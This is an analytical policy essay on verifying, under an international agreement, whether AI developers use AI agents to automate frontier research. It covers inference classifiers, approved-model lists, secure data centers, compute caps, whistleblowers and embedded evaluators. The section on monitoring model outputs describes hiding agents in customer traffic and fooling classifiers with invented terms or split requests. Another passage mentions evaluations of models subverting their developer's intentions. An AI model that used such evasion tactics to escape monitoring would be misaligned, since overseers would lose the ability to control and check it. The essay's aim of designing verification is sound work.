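Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the index, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges problems that include using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and lacking a standard method. Claude may overrate its own contribution, or the records may describe an agent's work in more detail than they describe the human discussion that led to it.

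An outsider with access to the records could have experts rate a random sample. For 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a 26% share would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74}{1000}}\approx1.4\ \text{percentage points}$$

A change in how raters judged the records could explain a rise from below 1% to 26%, which is too large to be sampling error. The outsider should therefore have the same people, or the same fixed model from another developer, rate the records from both months without knowing the dates. The index also depends on how Anthropic divides work into tasks. It would exaggerate Claude's role if Anthropic counted ten small AI-led repairs as ten tasks and a human-led research programme as one.

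The agents leave records that are harder to misread than Slack messages. An outsider could count the agents, see which account or program started each one, and compare the computing they used with the chips' total activity. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. It is easier to verify how much computing a group of agents used than what they used it for. Anthropic estimated that 12% of the computing for AI-driven research in one July week went to safety work, a figure the company considers conservative, according to Business Today. Safety agents also write training code and run experiments on models, so someone has to judge which projects count as safety work.

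Anthropic plans to let outsiders make such checks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to employees'. The company's post more specifically compares their access with that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor the index, among other things. Outsiders' ratings would be a clear improvement, although a foreign government would still have to trust the evaluators.

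METR's recent work at Anthropic is a reason to want more than published figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Access still left some doubt, as METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on its judgment.

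Even an accurate count of agents would leave their effect on progress uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate and offers a guess that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. An inspector who knew exactly how much work the agents did could therefore reach very different conclusions about the danger.

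### Monitoring what models write

Outsiders who are given access to a cooperative company can study its agents in detail. An agreement between rival states would also have to cover developers that want to hide their agents. Scher discusses several ways to restrict how models are used. Another safeguard would be to review training again whenever a developer changes a model. These measures differ in what they reveal and how many chips they must cover.

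| Remedy | What inspectors monitor | Cost in privacy | Chips to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on inference | Prompts, use of tools and outputs | Programs read customers' conversations and the developer's research | Nearly every cluster that could run a capable model |
| List of approved models | The identity of the model on each chip | Conversations stay private, but chips must identify proprietary models | Nearly every cluster that could run a capable model |
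| Weights confined to secured data centers | What enters and leaves the building | Small if inspectors measure only the amount of data, large if they read it | The secured buildings, if no copy exists elsewhere |
| Inspection after each further training stage | The new code, data and weights | Training secrets are exposed again, but not conversations | Every cluster that could train the model further |

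The most direct method is to have a classifier read everything a model receives and produces. Scher considers this one of the best ways to monitor declared organisations. The software could keep the content private by default and pass a case to a person only when necessary. Companies already use classifiers to detect prohibited uses, and he expects adding AI research to the list to be fairly easy. Anthropic's monitoring suggests that a program can check agents' actions on a large scale. It is harder to prove to an outsider that no agents are running elsewhere.

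Suppose a developer hides 30,000 research agents in the traffic of the 10 million customers from the earlier example. They would generate about 11% of all tokens. If a fraction $s$ of the tokens is research, and the classifier flags a fraction $t$ of research and $f$ of everything else, it will flag a share of

$$q=st+(1-s)f$$

With $t=90\%$ and $f=3\%$, the flagged share would be 13% with the hidden agents and 3% without them, an obvious difference. With only 1,000 hidden agents, the share would be 3.4%. The inspector could not tell whether the extra 0.4 percentage points came from those agents, a small error in the estimate of $f$, or a few more customers who do AI research themselves.

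A developer could also try to deceive the classifier by having agents describe an experiment in invented terms or split it into harmless-looking requests. Scher compares these tricks to the jailbreaks that get past existing classifiers. A state could also have good reasons to object to the monitoring, since the same software that looks for AI research could search customers' conversations for political dissent or company secrets. Inspectors would need a way to show that it was not doing so.

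Coverage is a more basic problem. If 30,000 agents need about 1,500 H100s for their own text, that is under 0.04% of the 4 million whose replacement cost Baker and colleagues calculated. Checking only the best-known laboratories would leave far more H100s than that unchecked. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 newsletter headlined "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". Scher concludes that inference monitoring could give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

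### Approved models and further training

A regime could let chips run only approved models instead of reading conversations. Scher prefers this to a list of banned models, because an untested model might be able to do prohibited research. A chip might identify its model by a hash of the weights. Even a small amount of fine-tuning would change the hash, and the model would no longer count as approved. This would catch fine-tuning that a single inspection misses.

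Deciding which models to approve is difficult because a good commercial coding assistant may also be a good research agent, and approving it would allow both uses. Developers could try to remove its research ability by filtering its training data, making it unlearn certain skills or training it to refuse, but Scher says none of these methods is robust yet. Scher and Thiergart discuss designing models that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024, they thought a few years of work would probably make this feasible for the systems of that time. A developer that controls the weights might still train the refusal away, so the approved list would also have to exclude any altered copy.

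Enforcing the list on someone else's hardware would also be difficult. The closest precedent Scher finds is digital rights management, the software that restricts copying of films and music, and it has a poor record. Chips outside the system could run anything. According to Epoch AI's listing, open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so an operator with such chips could get a fairly recent model without stealing one.

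Reinspecting a model after each further training stage would show changes to its weights and the data behind them, but inspectors would first have to learn that the stage had happened. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 560 million tokens takes about $1.6\times10^{20}$ FLOP. If the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It treated this extra training as a separate run, the run would be about 60 times smaller than the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which the treaty requires a report. A rule could require a report of every change to an inspected model, however small, but commercial developers update their products often, so this could mean a constant stream of reviews. Inspectors might also never be called back for the change that mattered, because a developer can add tools or change the instructions without changing the weights.

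### Keeping the weights in one building

Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor because inspectors must know about every copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and then watching that building closely. Inspectors would then have to monitor only the chips in a few known places instead of nearly all chips, provided nobody had copied the weights before they went in.

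RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for data centers that would protect models from the most capable foreign governments. The design would divide the system into strictly separate parts and use data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that critical components behave as intended. RAND says developers could build these centers today with proven technologies, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

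A center with fixed software and restricted access would also make it harder to give a model new tools or train it further without leaving a trace. But the design is meant to keep thieves out. It would not stop the owner, who is the arms inspector's concern, from changing the software unless the other side helped to control the building. RAND notes that limited connectivity and the other constraints make the centers unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most customers would therefore use models elsewhere, and a government would be especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors to a national security site.

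Scher and Thiergart describe a less demanding option, which is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but very slowly with the outside. The outside connection is fast enough for text but too slow for the gradients that chips must share when they train a large model together. Inspectors could enforce this limit with physical access to the machines, without access to the code.

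On the assumptions used earlier, 128 chips could run about 2,600 agents, which together would write about half a megabyte of text a second. A connection limited to that speed would take more than two weeks to transmit a full copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights, even if they were compressed to half a byte per parameter. The limit would slow down theft and hinder large training runs, but it would not stop the agents from working on AI research.

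### Would internal use look different in a bid?

Counting a developer's research agents reveals little more about its purpose than the run's own records do, because companies with ordinary products already use thousands of these agents. Suppose 95% of developers making a bid and 80% of commercial frontier developers run more than 10,000 agents on internal research. Finding more than 10,000 agents would then raise the probability of a bid from 5% to only 5.9%.

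Logs of what the agents do should be much more informative, because inspectors could use them to check whether people still make the research decisions. Suppose agents make most of those decisions in 80% of bids but at 2% of commercial developers. Finding this in the logs would then have a likelihood ratio of 40 and raise the probability of a bid to 68%. That ratio is much higher than the illustrative 6 for reinforcement learning environments, but 95% confidence would require 361.

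The advantage may shrink. METR found signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role at Anthropic. If 40% of commercial developers reached the same level of autonomy, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability to 9.5%. Inspectors could still report that AI was doing the research without people, which an agreement might prohibit, but they would have a harder time showing that anyone had planned it.

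The evidence also comes late. A developer can prepare for a recursion while people approve every step, then remove the approvals without changing the weights or adding chips. Inspectors who visited once a year might miss the whole transition. Even with continuous access, they would get their clearest sign only after the recursion had begun.

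## Research and small experiments outside the inspected run

Inspectors could have complete records of a training run, and of everything the developer later did with the model, and still miss most of the research behind the run. Researchers usually test a new idea first by training small models with and without it. They drop most ideas at that stage and test the rest on larger models before committing months of computing to a frontier run. Olmo 3's data mixture, for example, was developed using a swarm of small models. The final run's code contains the ideas that survived such tests, but not the experiments themselves or any indication of whether people or AI systems ran them.

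### How developers divide their computing

Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024 from press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. OpenAI listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, after spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024, which brought the total for research and development to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final runs of the released models cost roughly $500 million altogether. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each.

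The estimate is rough, but even with the highest value for every input, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
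|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released, as well as for testing new ideas. These figures are shares of spending, not of computing operations. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail or researchers stop to fix bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

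OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer breakdown, although its budget is now much larger. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, including what it needs to serve customers. If a tenth of the $19 billion projected for research and development still went to final runs, the remaining $17 billion would rent nearly a million H100s for a year at $2 an hour each.

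Heavy spending on experiments is therefore normal for a company with products to sell, and an inspector could infer almost nothing from it. If 95% of bids and 90% of commercial developers used most of their research computing outside final runs, this finding would raise the probability of a bid from 5% to 5.3%. The content of the experiments would be more informative, but inspectors admitted only to the final run would not see it.

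### How little computing new methods have needed

Some of the research that matters could also happen outside the large developers' clusters. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. He chose methods the developers had used rather than the most cited ones. For each, he estimated the total operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including those for comparison tests, and recorded the peak speed of the hardware. Some of the figures came from the papers' authors.

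The table gives a selection. It converts hardware speed to H100 equivalents at 1,000 trillion operations a second each, the round figure Barnett uses.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | The basic design of most current language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
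| PTD-P | 2021 | Combines three ways of splitting training across chips | Negligible | 479 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance the size of a model against the amount of data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not known |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a central calculation in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Reduces the memory a model needs for long texts | 1.56 × 10²³ | Not known |

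Barnett asked how many of the 36 researchers could have developed under a cap on computing. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Scher restates the finding as fewer than eight H100 equivalents, or around $10^{21}$ FLOP. Next to a frontier run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, half the size that Greenblatt guessed for Mythos Preview, this is tiny:

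$$\frac{10^{21}}{5\times10^{26}}=\frac{1}{500{,}000}$$

Eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need less than four days:

$$\frac{10^{21}}{8\times10^{15}\times0.4}\approx 3.1\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds}\approx 3.6\ \text{days}$$

At 15% of peak, the low end of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, it would take nearly ten days.

However, the two caps do not allow the same half of the innovations. Nine took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they speed up a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. But several of these nine are methods for coordinating large clusters, and their inventors tested them on dozens or hundreds of H100 equivalents. In Barnett's full list, 18 innovations took less than $10^{21}$ FLOP, and 14 of the 23 with known hardware used no more than eight H100 equivalents. Only 11 are known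 to meet both caps.

The small figures also come mostly from older work. None of the eight innovations dated 2024 took less than $10^{21}$ FLOP, and their median was about $1.2\times10^{23}$, which would occupy eight H100s for more than a year or about 120 for a month. That median is still about 1/4,000 of the frontier run. Excluding innovations with negligible operations, Barnett found that the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If the trend continued, the median would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028, and the median hardware would be around 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, but that caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

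Other weaknesses in the data mean that Barnett's figures could understate or overstate the compute needed to develop new methods. Published papers omit most failed attempts, and later researchers often used much more compute to confirm that a method worked at scale. Barnett also had no access to the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he did not cover post-training. But his figures estimate the compute that researchers used when they had little reason to save it, and some could have managed with less. Under a cap, they could have stopped unpromising experiments sooner or worked on methods that take less compute to test.

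### Why size still matters

Many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, according to a 2025 interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google that Scher cites. Finding out which ideas are worth keeping requires larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

One study estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later measured how the gain from a method depends on the amount of computing used in training, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They define the gain as a function $f(C)$, where training with the new method on $C/f(C)$ operations gives the same performance as training with the old one on $C$ operations, so a method with a gain of 10 needs a tenth of the computing.

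The researchers first took a small modern Transformer and reversed individual improvements, such as a different way of encoding word order. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped: multiplying them together, along with the gain from moving from older networks to the Transformer, predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the combined improvements gave only 7.9 times.

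They then trained models of different sizes to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that was common before it. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The reason is that its error falls faster as computing grows. If the reducible part of the error is proportional to $C^{-b_1}$ for the old method and $C^{-b_2}$ for the new one, then

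$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-b_1/b_2}$$

The gain is the same at every size if the exponents are equal, but keeps growing with size if $b_2$ is larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated that the Transformer's gain there was a factor of 352. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, whose benefit also depends on scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they could account for contributed 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

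This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters. They also tested no changes in data and nothing from after 2023. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another reason for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If computing had stayed scarce, they might have looked for, and found, methods that help small runs.

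The Transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors used $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and most of its value appeared later, on clusters thousands of times as large. Inspectors of large runs would have missed the discovery but could have noticed its later use, which is what a review for novel methods is meant to detect. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. A group without a large cluster might therefore discard a method that would work well at scale.

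A small group can still affect how much a large cluster achieves. *Rethinking LLM Advancement (2025)* compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better despite taking 30.8 million chip-hours on more capable chips. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is roughly right, better methods saved about nine-tenths of the chip time. A limit on the size of runs would then restrict what developers can achieve much less than before, even if everyone obeyed it.

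### Does computing limit automated research?

How much could happen outside the large clusters also depends on whether AI researchers would need more chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

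Here $K$ is the computing available for experiments, $L$ is the amount of thinking that people or AI systems do, $\gamma$ sets the relative weight of the two, and $\sigma$ measures how easily one can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through better-designed and better-chosen experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much thinking is added. With equal weights and a fixed supply of chips, multiplying the thinking by 1,000 would multiply research effort by 266 if $\sigma$ were 2, but by only about 2 if it were 0.5.

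Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Their first model gave about 2.6. Their second measured computing by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run. Because frontier models had grown so much, each of these experiments needed more computing, and the estimate fell to about zero. AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal on existing chips if the first estimate is right, but hardly at all if the second is.

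They had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and had to guess some of the most important values, including the ratio of research to training computing, which they assumed was always one to three. A constant error in that ratio would not affect their estimates of $\sigma$, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second estimate. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' later review, which calls the findings inconclusive.

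The review asks when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any more chips or staff. Three quantities, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}}\times\ \varepsilon\ \times\underbrace{6.5}_{\text{capability gained from better algorithms}}>1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index, and it would have to exceed about 0.15. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, or only 9% per point ($4^{1/16}\approx1.09$). Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. They expect $\varepsilon$ to be rising, but shortages of computing could push it down again. They also use a framework by Tom Davidson and colleagues to consider the case in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. Computing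 could then limit research at any given moment without stopping the acceleration, but the developer would have to buy hardware that inspectors might be able to count.

Developers have said little that would settle the question. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently found it worthwhile to give agents chips that could have run experiments. But it did not publish the starting share, and a 100-fold rise from 0.1% would reach only 10%. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements that help it run more efficiently. An agent can check many such improvements by running the new code and timing it. Testing a new model design requires training a model, so a chip shortage would probably hold back that kind of research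 more.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)*, a more recent economic model, leaves limits on computing power for experiments to future research. For now, governments designing an inspection regime cannot assume that a shortage of chips will keep automated research inside the large clusters.

### When AI systems do the research

Inspectors can also watch researchers instead of chips, as long as humans do the research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI. The count could be as low as a few thousand if it covered only the technical staff of the leading companies, or in the tens of millions if it included every software engineer. A government that recruited many of the best researchers for a secret project would risk someone noticing their absence. Most people would also obey a law against frontier AI work. Scher guesses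 that a ban would reduce such work to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

Both advantages shrink once AI systems can do the work. On the earlier assumption of 20 agents per H100, about 1,000 chips could generate the text for 20,000 agents, roughly the number of people in the field. The agents would need more chips for their experiments, and those that Kirgis and colleagues tested did open-ended research poorly. But better agents would not have to leave another job, and a ban would deter only the few people in charge of them. However, Scher notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer moral and legal objections for AI systems than for people, which would make it easier.

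That monitoring would have to cover inference, which is hard because copies of a model can run on small clusters almost anywhere. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy, even if it had. He therefore thinks it would be far easier to prevent the training of a model that can automate AI research than to contain one afterwards.

### How far monitoring would have to extend

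Each extension of monitoring would cover more of the research, but at a growing cost in access and effort.

| What inspectors monitor | Research it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The final run | The methods and data that the developer chose to scale up | Roughly 77–90% of R&D spending on computing at the three companies above |
| Every job on a declared developer's clusters | Its experiments, abandoned runs and research agents | Research by everyone else |
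| Every cluster large enough for a frontier run | Other organisations' attempts to scale up new methods | Experiments on smaller clusters |
| Every cluster of more than eight H100s | Most experiments as large as those of 2024 | Work on the scale of the original Transformer |

Extending inspection from the final run to all of a declared developer's jobs would probably improve verification the most for the effort, because the chips are in known buildings and the developer already logs their use. It would also expose many more trade secrets, including failed experiments, and require inspectors to judge thousands of small jobs.

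Extending inspection beyond the known developers is harder. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, so inspectors could cover nearly all of it, but the part they missed could still be important. If they missed 1% of the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate, those 40,000 chips could perform about $5\times10^{26}$ operations in a year at 40% of peak speed. That is as much computation as the frontier run in the earlier comparison, or 500,000 experiments of $10^{21}$ FLOP each.

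The smallest cluster worth monitoring would also shrink as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply slower progress for small models, about 1.5 times a year according to Cunningham and colleagues. If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ each year, an ability that now takes $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP would come within the draft treaty's ceiling of $10^{24}$ after $\ln 500/\ln r$ years:

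| Yearly improvement | Years until $10^{24}$ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 |
| 3 times | 5.7 |
| 60 times | 1.5 |

Governments could lower the ceiling as this happened, restrict the research that causes it, or both. Lower ceilings would bring universities, small companies and eventually owners of a few chips under inspection. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer has, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

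## Evidence from staff, plans and resident inspectors

Small research clusters may be impossible to find, but the people who use them know what their research is for. Managers discuss a project's purpose in meetings, write it into budgets and explain it to new colleagues. Someone who heard a developer decide to take humans out of its research could tell an inspector more about a training run's purpose than the inspector could learn from the whole training log. But people can lie, misunderstand a plan or keep quiet.

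### Whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, and also offers them anonymity and protection from retaliation. Scher recommends this model for exposing secret AI projects, possibly with a promise of asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved in a violation.

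If $n$ people know about a bid and each has an independent probability $p$ of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is $1-(1-p)^n$. The numbers in this table are illustrative. The last column again uses a 5% starting probability of a bid and a false-report rate of zero.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report | Probability of a bid if nobody reports |
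|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 0.03% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 4.9% |

If no staff report a violation, that is very reassuring when 500 people are each slightly inclined to talk, but barely reassuring when there are only 20 loyal people. Automation makes small projects more likely, because AI agents can replace most of the staff who might have talked. Staff also don't decide independently whether to talk, since one prosecution could silence a whole laboratory.

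A report would not be conclusive either. If employees at 2% of commercial developers mistakenly reported a bid, a report under the conditions in the top row would raise the probability of a bid to only 72%. Such mistakes are likely because an engineer who sees agents launching experiments may not know whether a manager still approves the experiments.

Staff may also be unsure what they can safely tell outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes how OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

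### Interviews and surprise inspections

Inspectors could question staff rather than wait for someone to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. At an AI laboratory, inspectors could ask several researchers separately who chose the last ten experiments and compare the answers with the job logs.

Outside evaluators already gather this kind of evidence from cooperative companies. For an October 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR's 2026 study of the company concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This finding is close to what an arms inspector would want to know.

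Interviewers will learn more by asking staff about events than by asking them for estimates. Inspectors can check the answer to "Who approved this run?" but not the answer to "How much faster does AI make you?" METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey about model use. It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

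Lie detectors would add little at present. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their personnel, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. He would use even a weak signal from a test to prompt further investigation.

Inspectors could also arrive before anyone had time to hide evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another, which has no right to refuse. No state has used this power. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari say that formal challenges tend not to happen when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that an unusual pattern of computing should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.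 This would help against hidden training runs, but it would rarely identify a bid, because a bid can use computing in the same way as a commercial run.

Internal documents would be the most valuable evidence from a surprise inspection. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so they often leave records. He suggests that inspectors could obtain search warrants from an international judge whom the host country had accepted.

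A genuine management decision to let AI run research without human approval, with a budget and a date, would be unusually strong evidence of a bid. If inspectors found such a decision in half of all bids and at one in a thousand commercial developers, the likelihood ratio would be 500, and finding one would raise the probability of a bid from 5% to 96%. The illustrative ratio for logs of agents' decisions was only 40. An exploratory memo would be much weaker evidence than a decision, since companies that publicly aim to automate research must produce many of them. Failing to find a decision would lower the probability only from 5% to 2.6%, because half of the bids in this example leave none to find.

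### Plans and signed statements

An agreement could require developers to state their plans in advance. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research with the verification authority, much as US researchers submit studies on people to ethics boards and drug companies submit clinical trials to the Food and Drug Administration. An automated reviewer could speed up review. Registration would mainly catch accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because the developer would have had to bypass the process or deceive the reviewers.

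A plan would help inspectors judge purpose only if it described what will happen after training as well as the run itself. It could state how many copies of the model the developer will use for research, what those copies may do without approval, and who chooses the experiments. An inspector could compare these statements with the copies' logs six months later. A discrepancy might only mean that the plan had changed, so developers would need a way to file amendments. But a developer could make the original plan meaningless by amending it too often, such as every week.

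OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, offers a model for a more demanding document. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. If a developer writes one before a run, an inspector can check its claims against what happens.

OpenAI has since asked Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, to examine four claims of this kind: that training did not reward subversion of the developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A claim that people approve every experiment would be easier to check, because inspectors could compare it with the job logs. But a safety case is an argument about risk, so a developer that believed it could control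 a fully automated laboratory could write a sincere one for a bid.

Signed statements require fewer resources. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions periodically declare that no restricted research is "active or planned". The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides a precedent by requiring chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports every quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Having several signatories makes it harder for one manager to hide a project, although employees can only attest to what they know. Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

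### Inspectors inside the laboratory

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher proposes something similar for the AI organisations most able to do restricted research. Such an inspector could notice if staff stopped meeting about experiments or managers stopped reading the results before approving the next run.

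Rival states have also accepted resident inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that they watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried an SS-20, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could do this from the gate, but inspectors checking the purpose of a training run would have to follow decisions inside the building, which a government would find much harder to accept.

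Two American companies have voluntarily begun to admit outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this access should let evaluators watch models develop during training, speak to employees and follow the company's decisions about how it builds and deploys models. An inspector would examine those decisions for evidence of a training run's purpose.

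Six METR staff are the first evaluators to have employee-level access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, as of 15 October, they had offices, company hardware and the promised access to internal systems. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted contents.

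Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are generally off limits. Not seeing the architecture would matter little to an inspector judging purpose, because it would look much the same whether or not the run was part of a bid. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access for now. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.

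OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo researchers are to work inside the company for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what they may see, including relevant code and datasets, the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning runs, and intermediate checkpoints. Reward records could help show what a developer was training a model to do. But Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and METR's first assessment covers only misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

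The limits on talking to staff matter more for verifying purpose. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask for others. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition, that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

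Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

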